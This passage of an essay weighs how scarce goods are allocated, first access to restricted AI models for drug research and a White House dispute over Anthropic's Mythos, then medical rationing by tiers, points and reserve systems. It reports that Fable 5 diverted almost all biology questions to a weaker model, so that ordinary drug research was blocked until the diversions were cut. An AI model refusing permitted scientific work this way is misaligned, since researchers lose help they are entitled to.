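This rule allocates access first by a pass-or-fail test and then by price. The criteria do not include how many people have a disease or whether they already have a treatment. A company working on another psoriasis pill and a laboratory working on untreatable tuberculosis count equally if both pass, and whichever has more money can then buy more use.

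OpenAI is more open about its criteria than the Seattle dialysis committee was, since it publishes them, and they are relevant to safety. Its appeals process is weaker. Applicants can follow the instructions in their decision notice or contact customer support, but OpenAI describes no independent review.

### Does vetting favour large companies?

Users are vetted because a model that helps design a medicine may also help design a weapon. Anthropic judged that its public model, Claude Fable 5, could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why it is hard to block only the dangerous requests. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom, and a request for help doing that could come from a drug researcher or from someone who wants to poison people.

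Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 but sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Researchers complained at once, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports. In August Anthropic cut the number of diverted questions by about 85%, but said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional drug development. Vetted life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

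A biological weapon could kill far more people than a delay to one laboratory's research, which is a good reason to screen applicants for danger. But some of the requirements also make it harder for small laboratories to qualify. Suppose it costs $100,000 a year to run secure systems and employ someone to oversee them. That is 0.01% of a drug company's $1 billion research budget, but 20% of a small laboratory's $500,000 budget.

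Stan (2026) makes a similar complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* about the US government's rules for reviewing new models. Large companies had seen the unpublished rules, but developers of open-source models were largely left out. The secrecy puts small companies at a further disadvantage, because they cannot prepare for a review without seeing its rules.

Small laboratories could share the cost of security. A university or research network could run one secure system, vet its members and take responsibility for them. OpenAI's approval covers only an organisation's own authorised staff, who may not share access with outsiders, so a network would need different terms.

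Both companies also offer free or discounted access. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promises 100,000 researchers free use of the company's leading models, so that the benefits are not "concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs". Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers 10,000 free or discounted places worldwide, and credits of up to $50,000 per project. Neither offer includes the restricted models. OpenAI runs its offer separately from GPT-Rosalind, and when Anthropic announced its offer, it still limited biologists and chemists to its weaker Opus models.

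The safety argument also depends on whether people can get equally capable models elsewhere. If anyone can download one, turning applicants away mainly hurts those honest enough to apply. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security think tank RUSI, says that downloadable models have closed much of the gap in cybersecurity. If the same happens in biology, companies will have less reason to keep small laboratories out.

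### The dispute over Mythos

In 2026 the US government also began to influence who could use the strongest models. Anthropic had considered the first version of Mythos too risky for general release and given it to about 50 organisations, including government agencies, so they could protect their computer systems. That spring it planned to add about 70 companies.

The White House objected to wider access. Officials believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors and worried that more users could limit the government's own use of the model, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. Neither account gives figures for Anthropic's capacity, so an outsider cannot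 tell who was right.

Part of the government was not ready to use Mythos, which the White House wanted to protect. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June, technology chiefs at federal agencies said they had no clear direction on how to obtain and use it.

In early June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off every foreign national, including those it employed, from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. RUSI explains that Anthropic shut out all its customers to be sure of complying.

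Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On the same day, OpenAI limited its own new model to customers the government had approved, but said this kind of approval process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

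The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach volatile and says it undercuts efforts to govern AI internationally. The plan to admit 150 organisations continued, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out that the department can withdraw access again.

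*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that the government had begun to decide which organisations could use new models before their general release. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that companies took part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* doubts this, given what had happened in June. A company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's product has a strong reason to submit its list of partners, even if no law requires it.

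By September the government had finished but not published its framework for testing new models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies wanted to become "trusted partners" with early access, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that nobody outside the government knew how membership worked.

### Is this like a claim on a scarce medicine?

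The White House's first objection resembles the wartime priority for penicillin, because in both cases a government wanted its own needs met before others used up a limited supply. But unlike a dose of penicillin given to a soldier, a chip can be used again when its job ends. Computing time is also easier to divide than a course of medicine, which may not work if a patient gets only half.

Suppose a company can supply 1,000 units of computing time a day. The government needs 200 and 50 organisations use 10 each, for a total of 700. If 70 more organisations want 10 each, demand rises to 1,400. The company could reserve 200 units for the government and divide the other 800 equally among the 120 organisations, giving each about 6.7. The first 50 would get a third less than before, but the government would lose nothing. A shortage of computing power therefore justifies guaranteeing the government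 a share, but not giving it a veto over who else may use the model.

Security could justify a veto, but it is a separate concern from capacity. It did not arise with penicillin, because nobody worried that a civilian with blood poisoning would use the drug to attack someone. Spare chips do not make it safe to admit a dangerous new user, so capacity should decide only whether to admit safe ones. Officials raised both concerns about Mythos, which made it harder to tell what Anthropic would have to prove to change their minds.

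The government also had conflicting roles. It was a customer for the model and controlled its export, while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court over how the armed forces could use the company's AI. A hospital would not let one patient decide who else could have a medicine, especially a patient in a legal dispute with the manufacturer.

The dispute was mainly about computer security, but drug researchers use the same models. Anthropic has worked with the government to set up access to Mythos for life scientists. The June order covered foreign nationals in every field, so a laboratory in Cape Town that had built its research around Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would have lost access overnight for reasons unrelated to its work.

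### Could diseases of the poor get a share?

Companies that pay for computing power will mostly work on diseases whose patients or insurers can pay for treatment. The owners of the models are starting to choose diseases too. Anthropic has set up a biology laboratory and wants to find treatments for rare diseases, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). Patients with rare diseases need the help, but American law already rewards companies for treating them. Malaria counts as rare under the same law because few Americans have it, but exclusive rights to sell a drug in the United States are worth little when nearly all the patients live elsewhere and most are too poor to make the drug profitable.

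*The Role of AI in Drug Discovery in Africa* (Chibale, 2026) reports that malaria killed about 600,000 people in 2023, some 95% of them in Africa. The continent has 20% of the world's disease burden but hosted only 2.2% of clinical trials from 2012 to 2023. This lack of local trials can harm patients even when a medicine reaches them. In 2015, Zimbabwe adopted the HIV drug efavirenz as a standard treatment, at a dose chosen for Europeans and Americans. About 20% of Africans have genetic variants that make them break the drug down slowly, compared with as few as 3% of Europeans and Americans, so many Zimbabweans were in effect taking an overdose.

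Chibale founded the H3D Centre, a drug discovery institute at the University of Cape Town. It had no AI specialists in 2021, when it began working with Ersilia, a non-profit that builds free AI tools for laboratories in poorer countries. H3D adopted a program called ZairaChem, which predicts whether a compound will act against malaria or tuberculosis, so that chemists can test the most promising ones first. The program needs little computing power. Staff train it on data from the centre's own experiments and retrain it every six months.

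H3D's experience suggests that laboratories can do useful work without the most advanced models. Running software on their own computers also means that no company or foreign government can switch it off. But Chibale's essay does not compare ZairaChem with GPT-Rosalind or Mythos, so it cannot show how much African researchers lose by not having them.

Other shortages may matter more. Chibale lists unreliable internet connections, too few trained scientists, falling donor funds and a lack of data from African patients. Drug companies hold large collections of data that outsiders cannot use, and Chibale argues that it would be unfair for them to keep this data private while expecting African institutes to share theirs. He suggests that the two sides train models jointly without handing over their data.

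AI companies could still reserve some access for neglected diseases. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* already offers sponsored access to developers working on defences against biological threats, including medicines. A programme for malaria and tuberculosis could follow the same model, but it would have to admit laboratories outside the United States, which the academic plan does not. It should also let groups such as Ersilia build tools for many laboratories at once. An independent body could choose the diseases by how many people they kill and how few treatments exist, so that the choice would not depend on what interests the company.

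The computing would cost the company little. If Anthropic's protein design test is representative, 100 targets would cost $1 million at the original price and perhaps $250,000 with the faster models. Anthropic's free places last one year, and a laboratory might value guaranteed access for several years more than a larger allowance for one.

Trials would cost far more than discovery. Suppose researchers find 100 candidates for $2.6 million each, the figure Santoro cites for one Insilico project. Discovery then costs $260 million. If half the candidates pass Phase 1 and 40% of those pass Phase 2, trials cost $1.45 billion at his average costs per phase. Free use of AI would save only part of the $260 million, since discovery also involves making and testing molecules. Donors should therefore let the companies provide the models, which they can do cheaply, and spend donor money on laboratory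 work and trials in the countries where the patients live.

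## Can several principles be combined in one scheme?

A rule based on one principle leaves out patients who have a good claim under another. In the invented example, ranking patients by urgency gives all 100 courses to group A, and ranking them by gain in survival gives all 100 to group B. Officials who want to use both principles can sort patients into tiers, score each patient on both principles and add the points, or divide the supply into shares and allocate each share by a different rule.

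### Tiers and points

In a tier system, nobody in the second tier gets treatment until everyone in the first has had it. When New York and Minnesota planned for a ventilator shortage, their committees wanted to favour health workers, who might recover and save others. But they feared that in some places this would leave no ventilators for anyone else, including children. Both committees gave up the idea, according to Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*.

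A point system counts several things at once. In 2009 Douglas White, who later led Pittsburgh's weighted lottery, and his colleagues proposed one for ventilators that many American hospitals and states adapted:

| | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ failure score | Below 6 | 6–9 | 10–12 | Above 12 |
| Other illnesses | None | Minor | Major | So severe that death is likely |
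| Age | 12–40 | 41–60 | 61–74 | Over 74 |

The patient with the lowest total goes first. A 65-year-old with an organ failure score of 7 and no other illness gets 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 points. The composite score for donor lungs also adds up several criteria.

A small change in the weights can shift every course of medicine from one group to another. Suppose officials score the invented patients by adding their risk of death to their gain in survival, with the gain multiplied by a weight, w. Group A scores 90 + 30w and group B scores 60 + 50w. If w is 1.4, group A gets every course, and if w is 1.6, group B does. Real patients vary more than these groups, so the switch would be less abrupt, but no weight guarantees that both groups get some of the medicine.

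Some committees left the hardest choices vague. In April 2020 Massachusetts published a precise points table for allocating ventilators, but said that essential health workers should get "heightened priority" without specifying how much priority that meant. Arizona listed several ways to break ties, such as favouring children, health workers or pregnant women, but did not say which to apply first. Doctors would have had to settle these questions at the bedside.

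### How a reserve system works

Pathak and his co-authors, who are economists, proposed a reserve system instead. Whoever designs one makes four decisions:

1. how to divide the supply into shares, such as one for health workers and one open to everybody
2. how many courses to put in each share
3. who is eligible for each share, and how to rank them
4. in what order to fill the shares.

New York could have reserved a fifth of its ventilators for health workers and left the rest open to all patients. This would have given health workers some priority without letting them take every ventilator.

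Pathak and colleagues set three minimum requirements. Patients get courses only from shares they are eligible for, no course sits unused while an eligible patient goes without, and nobody gets a course from a share while someone ranked higher for that share gets nothing. They proved that an allocation meets all three if and only if officials can set a cut-off for each share so that the patients who reach at least one cut-off, and only those patients, get a course. A hospital can publish the cut-offs so that patients can check their own results.

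To find such an allocation, a computer first gives each patient an ordered list of the shares they are eligible for. Every patient applies to the first share on their list. The computer provisionally assigns each share's courses to its highest-ranked applicants and rejects the rest, who apply to the next share on their lists. This continues until no rejected patient has any shares left to apply to. The lists are artificial, because patients do not care which share their course comes from, but the order of the shares affects who gets treated.

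Suppose a hospital has three courses of a medicine and reserves one for nurses. Four patients need treatment. From largest to smallest expected benefit, they are Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev. Ana and Dev are nurses. If the hospital allocates the two unreserved courses first, Ana and Ben get them, and Dev gets the reserved one. If it allocates the reserved course first, Ana gets it, and the other two go to Ben and Carla. The hospital reserves a third of its supply for nurses in both cases, but the order determines whether Carla or Dev is treated.

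*Reserve system design for allocation of scarce medical resources in a pandemic* (Pathak, Persad and colleagues, 2022) gives a larger example. A hospital has 100 intensive-care beds for 80 essential medical workers and 120 other patients, and the two groups are equally likely to benefit. The hospital ranks patients by expected benefit and reserves 20 beds for the workers.

| Rule | Beds for medical workers | Beds for others |
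|---|---|---|
| No priority | 40 | 60 |
| Workers always first | 80 | 20 |
| 20 reserved beds, filled last | 52 | 48 |
| 20 reserved beds, filled first | 40 | 60 |

If the hospital fills the reserved beds first, they go to the 20 workers who would benefit most. Those workers would have won open beds anyway, so the reserve changes nothing here. It only guarantees the group a minimum number of beds. If the hospital fills the reserved beds last, they go to workers who narrowly missed an open bed, so the group gets extra beds.

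Shares are harder to allocate when some patients qualify for several and others for only one. Suppose one course is reserved for children and another for people who took part in the drug's trials. A child who was in a trial qualifies for both courses, while another child qualifies only for the children's course. If the child from the trial takes the children's course, the other course may go unused while the second child gets nothing. In *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing*, Aziz and Brandl (2021) devised a rule that always uses as many courses as possible, even when each share ranks patients differently. The rule also gives patients no reason to hide that they qualify for a share.

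### Antibodies in Massachusetts

In November 2020 the FDA authorised the first antibody treatments for people with mild or moderate COVID-19 who were at high risk of becoming seriously ill. Massachusetts advised its hospitals to give priority to patients who were 65 or over or severely obese, and to draw lots if there were still too many patients. It also told them to reserve 20% of places for people from socially vulnerable neighbourhoods or towns with many infections, and to fill those places last.

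The state reserved 20% of places because about 60% of its COVID-19 cases were in the more vulnerable half of neighbourhoods. If people from those neighbourhoods made up half of the applicants, they would get half of the open places (40% of the total) plus the reserved 20%. Their share of the treatment would then match their share of the cases.

Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group, began using the scheme that December. *A Novel Approach to Equitable Distribution of Scarce Therapeutics* (Rubin, Dryden-Peterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. At first a computer entered eligible patients automatically, so that people with attentive doctors had no advantage. Patients had to start treatment within four days of a positive test. When eligible patients outnumbered the next day's places, the hospital drew lots for the unreserved places. It then offered the reserved places to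 patients from the most vulnerable quarter of neighbourhoods, followed by those from towns with the most infections. Any reserved places left over went to the next patients in the draw.

| Patients from the most vulnerable quarter of neighbourhoods | With the reserve | Estimate for a plain lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those offered treatment | 27.0% | 19.8% |
| Share of those treated | 25.3% | 17.6% |

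46 patients from these neighbourhoods got the antibodies, an estimated 14 more than in a plain lottery. Three of the economists who designed the scheme co-wrote the study, and the estimate assumes that nothing else would have changed. But the direction of the effect is to be expected, since reserved places that are filled last add to a group's total.

Low uptake was a bigger problem than the allocation rule. Rubin and colleagues report that staff telephoned 480 patients but treated only 191. Of the others, 132 declined, and most of the rest were ineligible or did not answer. People from the most vulnerable neighbourhoods made up 20% of the patients referred but 32% of those who declined. The hospital later accepted only patients whose doctors had already discussed the treatment with them. This avoided many wasted calls but risked favouring people with good access to a doctor.

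*Those at highest risk for severe COVID-19 often least likely to get* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2022) reports that across the United States, the over-65s at highest risk were often the least likely to get antibodies. A reserve cannot help patients who are never entered in the draw. *The Penn Medicine COVID-19 Therapeutics Committee* describes how the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals tried to reach more people by letting community clinics refer patients through an online form.

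### Two orders for the same vaccine

Britain vaccinated mainly by age. Care-home residents and their carers came first, then people over 80 and front-line health and social care workers. The programme then moved down in five-year age bands to people aged 50, adding people with serious illnesses along the way. Most other workers got no priority for their jobs.

In the United States, a federal advisory committee recommended giving Covid-19 vaccines first to health workers and care-home residents. People over 75 and front-line essential workers, such as teachers and grocery staff, came next. A third phase combined people aged 65 to 74, younger people with high-risk medical conditions and all other essential workers. States were free to change this order, and many of them did so.

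Britain vaccinated people faster at first. By mid-February 2021 it had given a first dose to about 15 million people, or 22% of its population, compared with about 12% in the United States. But Britain was delaying second doses so that more people could have a first. The gap in total doses was smaller, at about 23 per 100 people in Britain compared with 16 in the United States.

Strict eligibility rules explain some of the American delay. On 12 January 2021, when the federal health secretary urged states to vaccinate everyone over 65, clinics had used only about a third of the doses delivered to them. In New York, the governor had threatened fines of up to $1 million for vaccinating people out of turn, and some clinics threw doses away because they could not find eligible patients in time. Staff shortages and the holidays also slowed the programme.

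The evidence on deaths comes mostly from models. Akbarpour and colleagues cite one by Bubar and colleagues, in which vaccinating older adults first prevented the most deaths and often saved the most years of life. Vaccinating younger people with many contacts prevented more infections. *Who Should Get Vaccines First?* (Weiss and Vellodi, 2021) instead puts people of intermediate vulnerability first and gives more weight to how many others they might meet. In its model, people can protect themselves by staying at home, and the most vulnerable have the strongest reason to do so. Care-home residents could not protect themselves this way, because staff had to come in and out. Comparing the two countries' death rates would not settle the question, because their lockdowns, variants and vaccines also differed.

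Age was a good basis for COVID-19 priority because it was easy for anyone to check and the risk of death rose steeply with it. Few diseases have such a convenient marker. For pulmonary fibrosis, a breathing test might come closest.

Vaccinating by age did not help the poor neighbourhoods that COVID-19 had hit hardest. In October 2020 the US National Academies recommended reserving 10% of the vaccine for the most vulnerable quarter of areas. At least 12 states used some form of reserve over the following months, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023). California reserved 40% for its most vulnerable quarter. Most of these schemes set priority by neighbourhood rather than race, which was legally safer. Vermont caused an uproar when it gave priority directly to Black residents and other minorities.

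A larger reserve can give a group less than a smaller one, depending on how the reserve is applied. In February 2021 Connecticut reserved 10% of its vaccine for vulnerable communities and filled that share last. Pathak and colleagues report that in March it announced a 25% reserve, but as a minimum guarantee. Suppose these communities had a quarter of the eligible people and would have got a quarter of the vaccine anyway. The first scheme would give them 10% plus a quarter of the other 90%, or 32.5%. The second would give them 25%, the same as with no reserve.

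### Priorities with prices

Akbarpour, Budish, Dworczak and Kominers would let officials use prices within a priority scheme. Their model assigns each person a dollar benefit from mixing with others, v, and a dollar benefit from avoiding infection, h. An unvaccinated person has to choose between the two and gets only the larger. A vaccinated person gets both, so the vaccine is worth the smaller of v and h to them. Vaccinating someone may also benefit other people, because that person no longer infects them or can go back to serving them.

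Suppose working in person is worth $5,000 to a taxi driver (v), and the risk of infection does him $1,000 of harm (h). He keeps driving without the vaccine, so getting it is worth $1,000 to him and another $4,000 to the passengers he might have infected. For a professor, v is $2,000 and h is $6,000. She teaches from home without the vaccine, so getting it is worth $2,000 to her, and her return to the classroom is worth $500 to her students. A sale would favour the professor, who would pay twice as much as the driver, but vaccinating the driver does twice as much good in total ($5,000 compared with $2,500). If officials can identify drivers as a group, they can vaccinate them first without charge.

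Akbarpour and colleagues first decide, for each group that officials can identify, whether to charge for doses or give them away at random. They charge only if the people who would pay more are generally those whose vaccination does the most good. They then compare groups and give the next dose wherever it is expected to do the most good. If every dose is free, the groups are vaccinated one after another, as in a tier system. If some groups pay, their turns overlap, and a teacher who would pay a lot may come before a health worker who would pay little.

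The scheme proposed by Akbarpour and colleagues and the reserve system can therefore produce similar timetables for different reasons. Pathak and his co-authors give each ethical aim its own share because they see no common scale for comparing the aims, while Akbarpour and colleagues use welfare weights to put everything on one scale.

The case for prices is weaker when a medicine treats a disease that does not spread. Treating one patient does not protect others from infection, so a price reveals less hidden information. The main remaining reason to sell some courses is revenue.

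### A reserve system for 400 patients

Suppose a committee reserves 40 of the 100 courses in the invented example for the sickest patients, 40 for those with the largest gain in survival, and 20 for a draw in which each of the remaining 320 patients has a one-in-16 chance. The last column compares each share with giving the same courses to group B, which saves the most lives.

| Share | Courses | Lives saved | Lives saved if group B got them | Cost in lives |
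|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest (group A) | 40 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| Largest gain in survival (group B) | 40 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Draw among the rest | 20 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Total | 100 | 37.8 | 50.0 | 12.2 |

The scheme saves about 38 lives on average, 7 more than an equal lottery. Patients in groups A and B each have about a 44% chance of treatment, and those in C and D about 6%. The share for the sickest and the draw each reduce the number of lives saved by about one for every five courses they allocate.

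Counting years of life makes the share for the sickest look much worse. The 40-40-20 split adds about 597 life-years, fewer than the 663 from an equal lottery, because the 40 courses for group A add only 60 years. The weighted draw that first set aside 50 courses for group B saved more lives (41) and added more life-years (794) than the split, but it gave patients in group A only a 15% chance of treatment. The committee should choose the split only if it believes that the sickest have a special claim.

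The filling order matters less here than in the intensive-care case. If the committee holds the draw first, among all 400 patients, groups C and D together get 10 courses instead of 12.5, and the scheme saves 38.3 lives.

Selling group D five of the courses meant for the draw would not reduce the number of lives saved either. The medicine raises survival by 30 percentage points in that group, compared with an average of 29 among the draw's winners. The objection to the sale is that it guarantees five rich patients the medicine and reduces the chance of getting it for everyone else in the draw.

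### Changing the shares as supply grows

Suppose more courses arrive in time for the same 400 patients, and the committee keeps the same percentages. Any reserved courses that a group cannot use go into the draw.

| Courses | Most lives any rule can save | Lives saved with 40-40-20 shares | Cost in lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 37.8 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 80 | 74.2 | 5.8 |
| 300 | 110 | 102.5 | 7.5 |
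| 400 | 125 | 125 | 0 |

The loss falls when the supply doubles, then rises again at 300 courses. At that point everyone in groups A and B has a course, and the draw divides the other 100 equally between C and D, although D gains twice as much in survival. Because the percentages chosen for the first batch do not determine how to divide these courses, the committee would have to decide whether to favour D to save more lives, favour C to add more years, or keep the draw.

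Passing on unused courses is essential. With 300 courses, the scheme reserves 120 for each of groups A and B, which have only 100 patients each. If the 40 surplus courses stayed in storage, nine more people would die.

New evidence can also be a reason to change the shares. Suppose results from the draw show that the medicine cuts group A's risk of death by only 10 percentage points instead of 30. The 40 courses for the sickest would then save 4 lives instead of 12. The number of lives lost by reserving those courses would double from 8 to 16, and few committees would want to keep the share that large.

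For a new medicine, the committee could begin with two shares, one for the sickest and one for a draw among everyone else the medicine might help. The committee would learn from the draw who benefits most, and could then move courses from it to a share for those patients. The National Academies' *Rapid Expert Consultation on Allocating COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody Therapies* (2021) similarly advised officials to keep studying whether the antibodies worked and for whom. The committee should announce in advance when it will review the shares and which results would change them. Otherwise, patients may suspect that it changed the shares to help a particular person.

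Shares can change quickly. Tennessee cut its reserve for vulnerable counties from 10% to 5% within about two months, before vaccination had properly begun. But when shares change often, doctors have to learn each new rule and patients cannot tell how long they will wait.

### Who could run it?

The federal government bought the supply of COVID-19 antibodies and gave it to the states, which decided where to send it. Most states left much of the work to local sites, according to *Using a web platform for equitable distribution of COVID-19 monoclonal antibodies*. When the Delta variant made antibodies scarce again in 2021, the federal government took back control of the supply (Persad, Peek and Shah, 2022, *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapies*).

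A medicine for a rarer disease needs a single national list from the start, because a hospital with four courses cannot reserve a tenth of them. A public committee could set the shares, and a body like those that allocate organs could keep the list and run the draws. Hospitals would confirm each patient's test results. The manufacturer would report its deliveries but have no say over the shares.

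Some preparation can happen before a shortage. In 2023 an advisory committee in Oregon endorsed a reserve system as its preferred way to combine several criteria in a health emergency, partly because free software for running one exists.

### Do the shares hide value judgements?

Critics object that a mixed scheme hides moral choices in technical numbers. In White's point system, being 61 instead of 60 counts as much against a patient as an organ failure score of 10 instead of 9, and no medical fact makes the two equal. A reserve system also requires such comparisons. When the committee gives 40 courses to the sickest, it accepts saving 12 lives in group A instead of 20 in group B, even if its members believe that urgency and benefit have no common scale.

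Defenders of reserves can reply that simple rules contain the same judgements in a more extreme form. Giving all 100 courses to group A leads to 20 more deaths, and a strict tier system puts one person in the top tier ahead of any number of people below it. With a reserve, the public can at least see the size of each share and argue about it. This reply is convincing about simple rules, but it assumes that people can tell what effect a share has from its size.

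Several principles often cannot be combined in one scheme. From 1999, Boston's public schools were supposed to reserve half of their places for children who lived nearby, as a compromise between parents who wanted local schools and parents who wanted more choice. Sönmez found that from 2005 to 2013, the way the school system handled those places removed almost all of the advantage for nearby children. The published figure was still 50%, so neither side had an obvious reason to complain.

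A committee that allocates medicine should therefore publish the shares and the order in which it fills them, and forecast how many patients from each group would get a course with and without the reserve. In Boston, such a forecast would have shown almost no difference.
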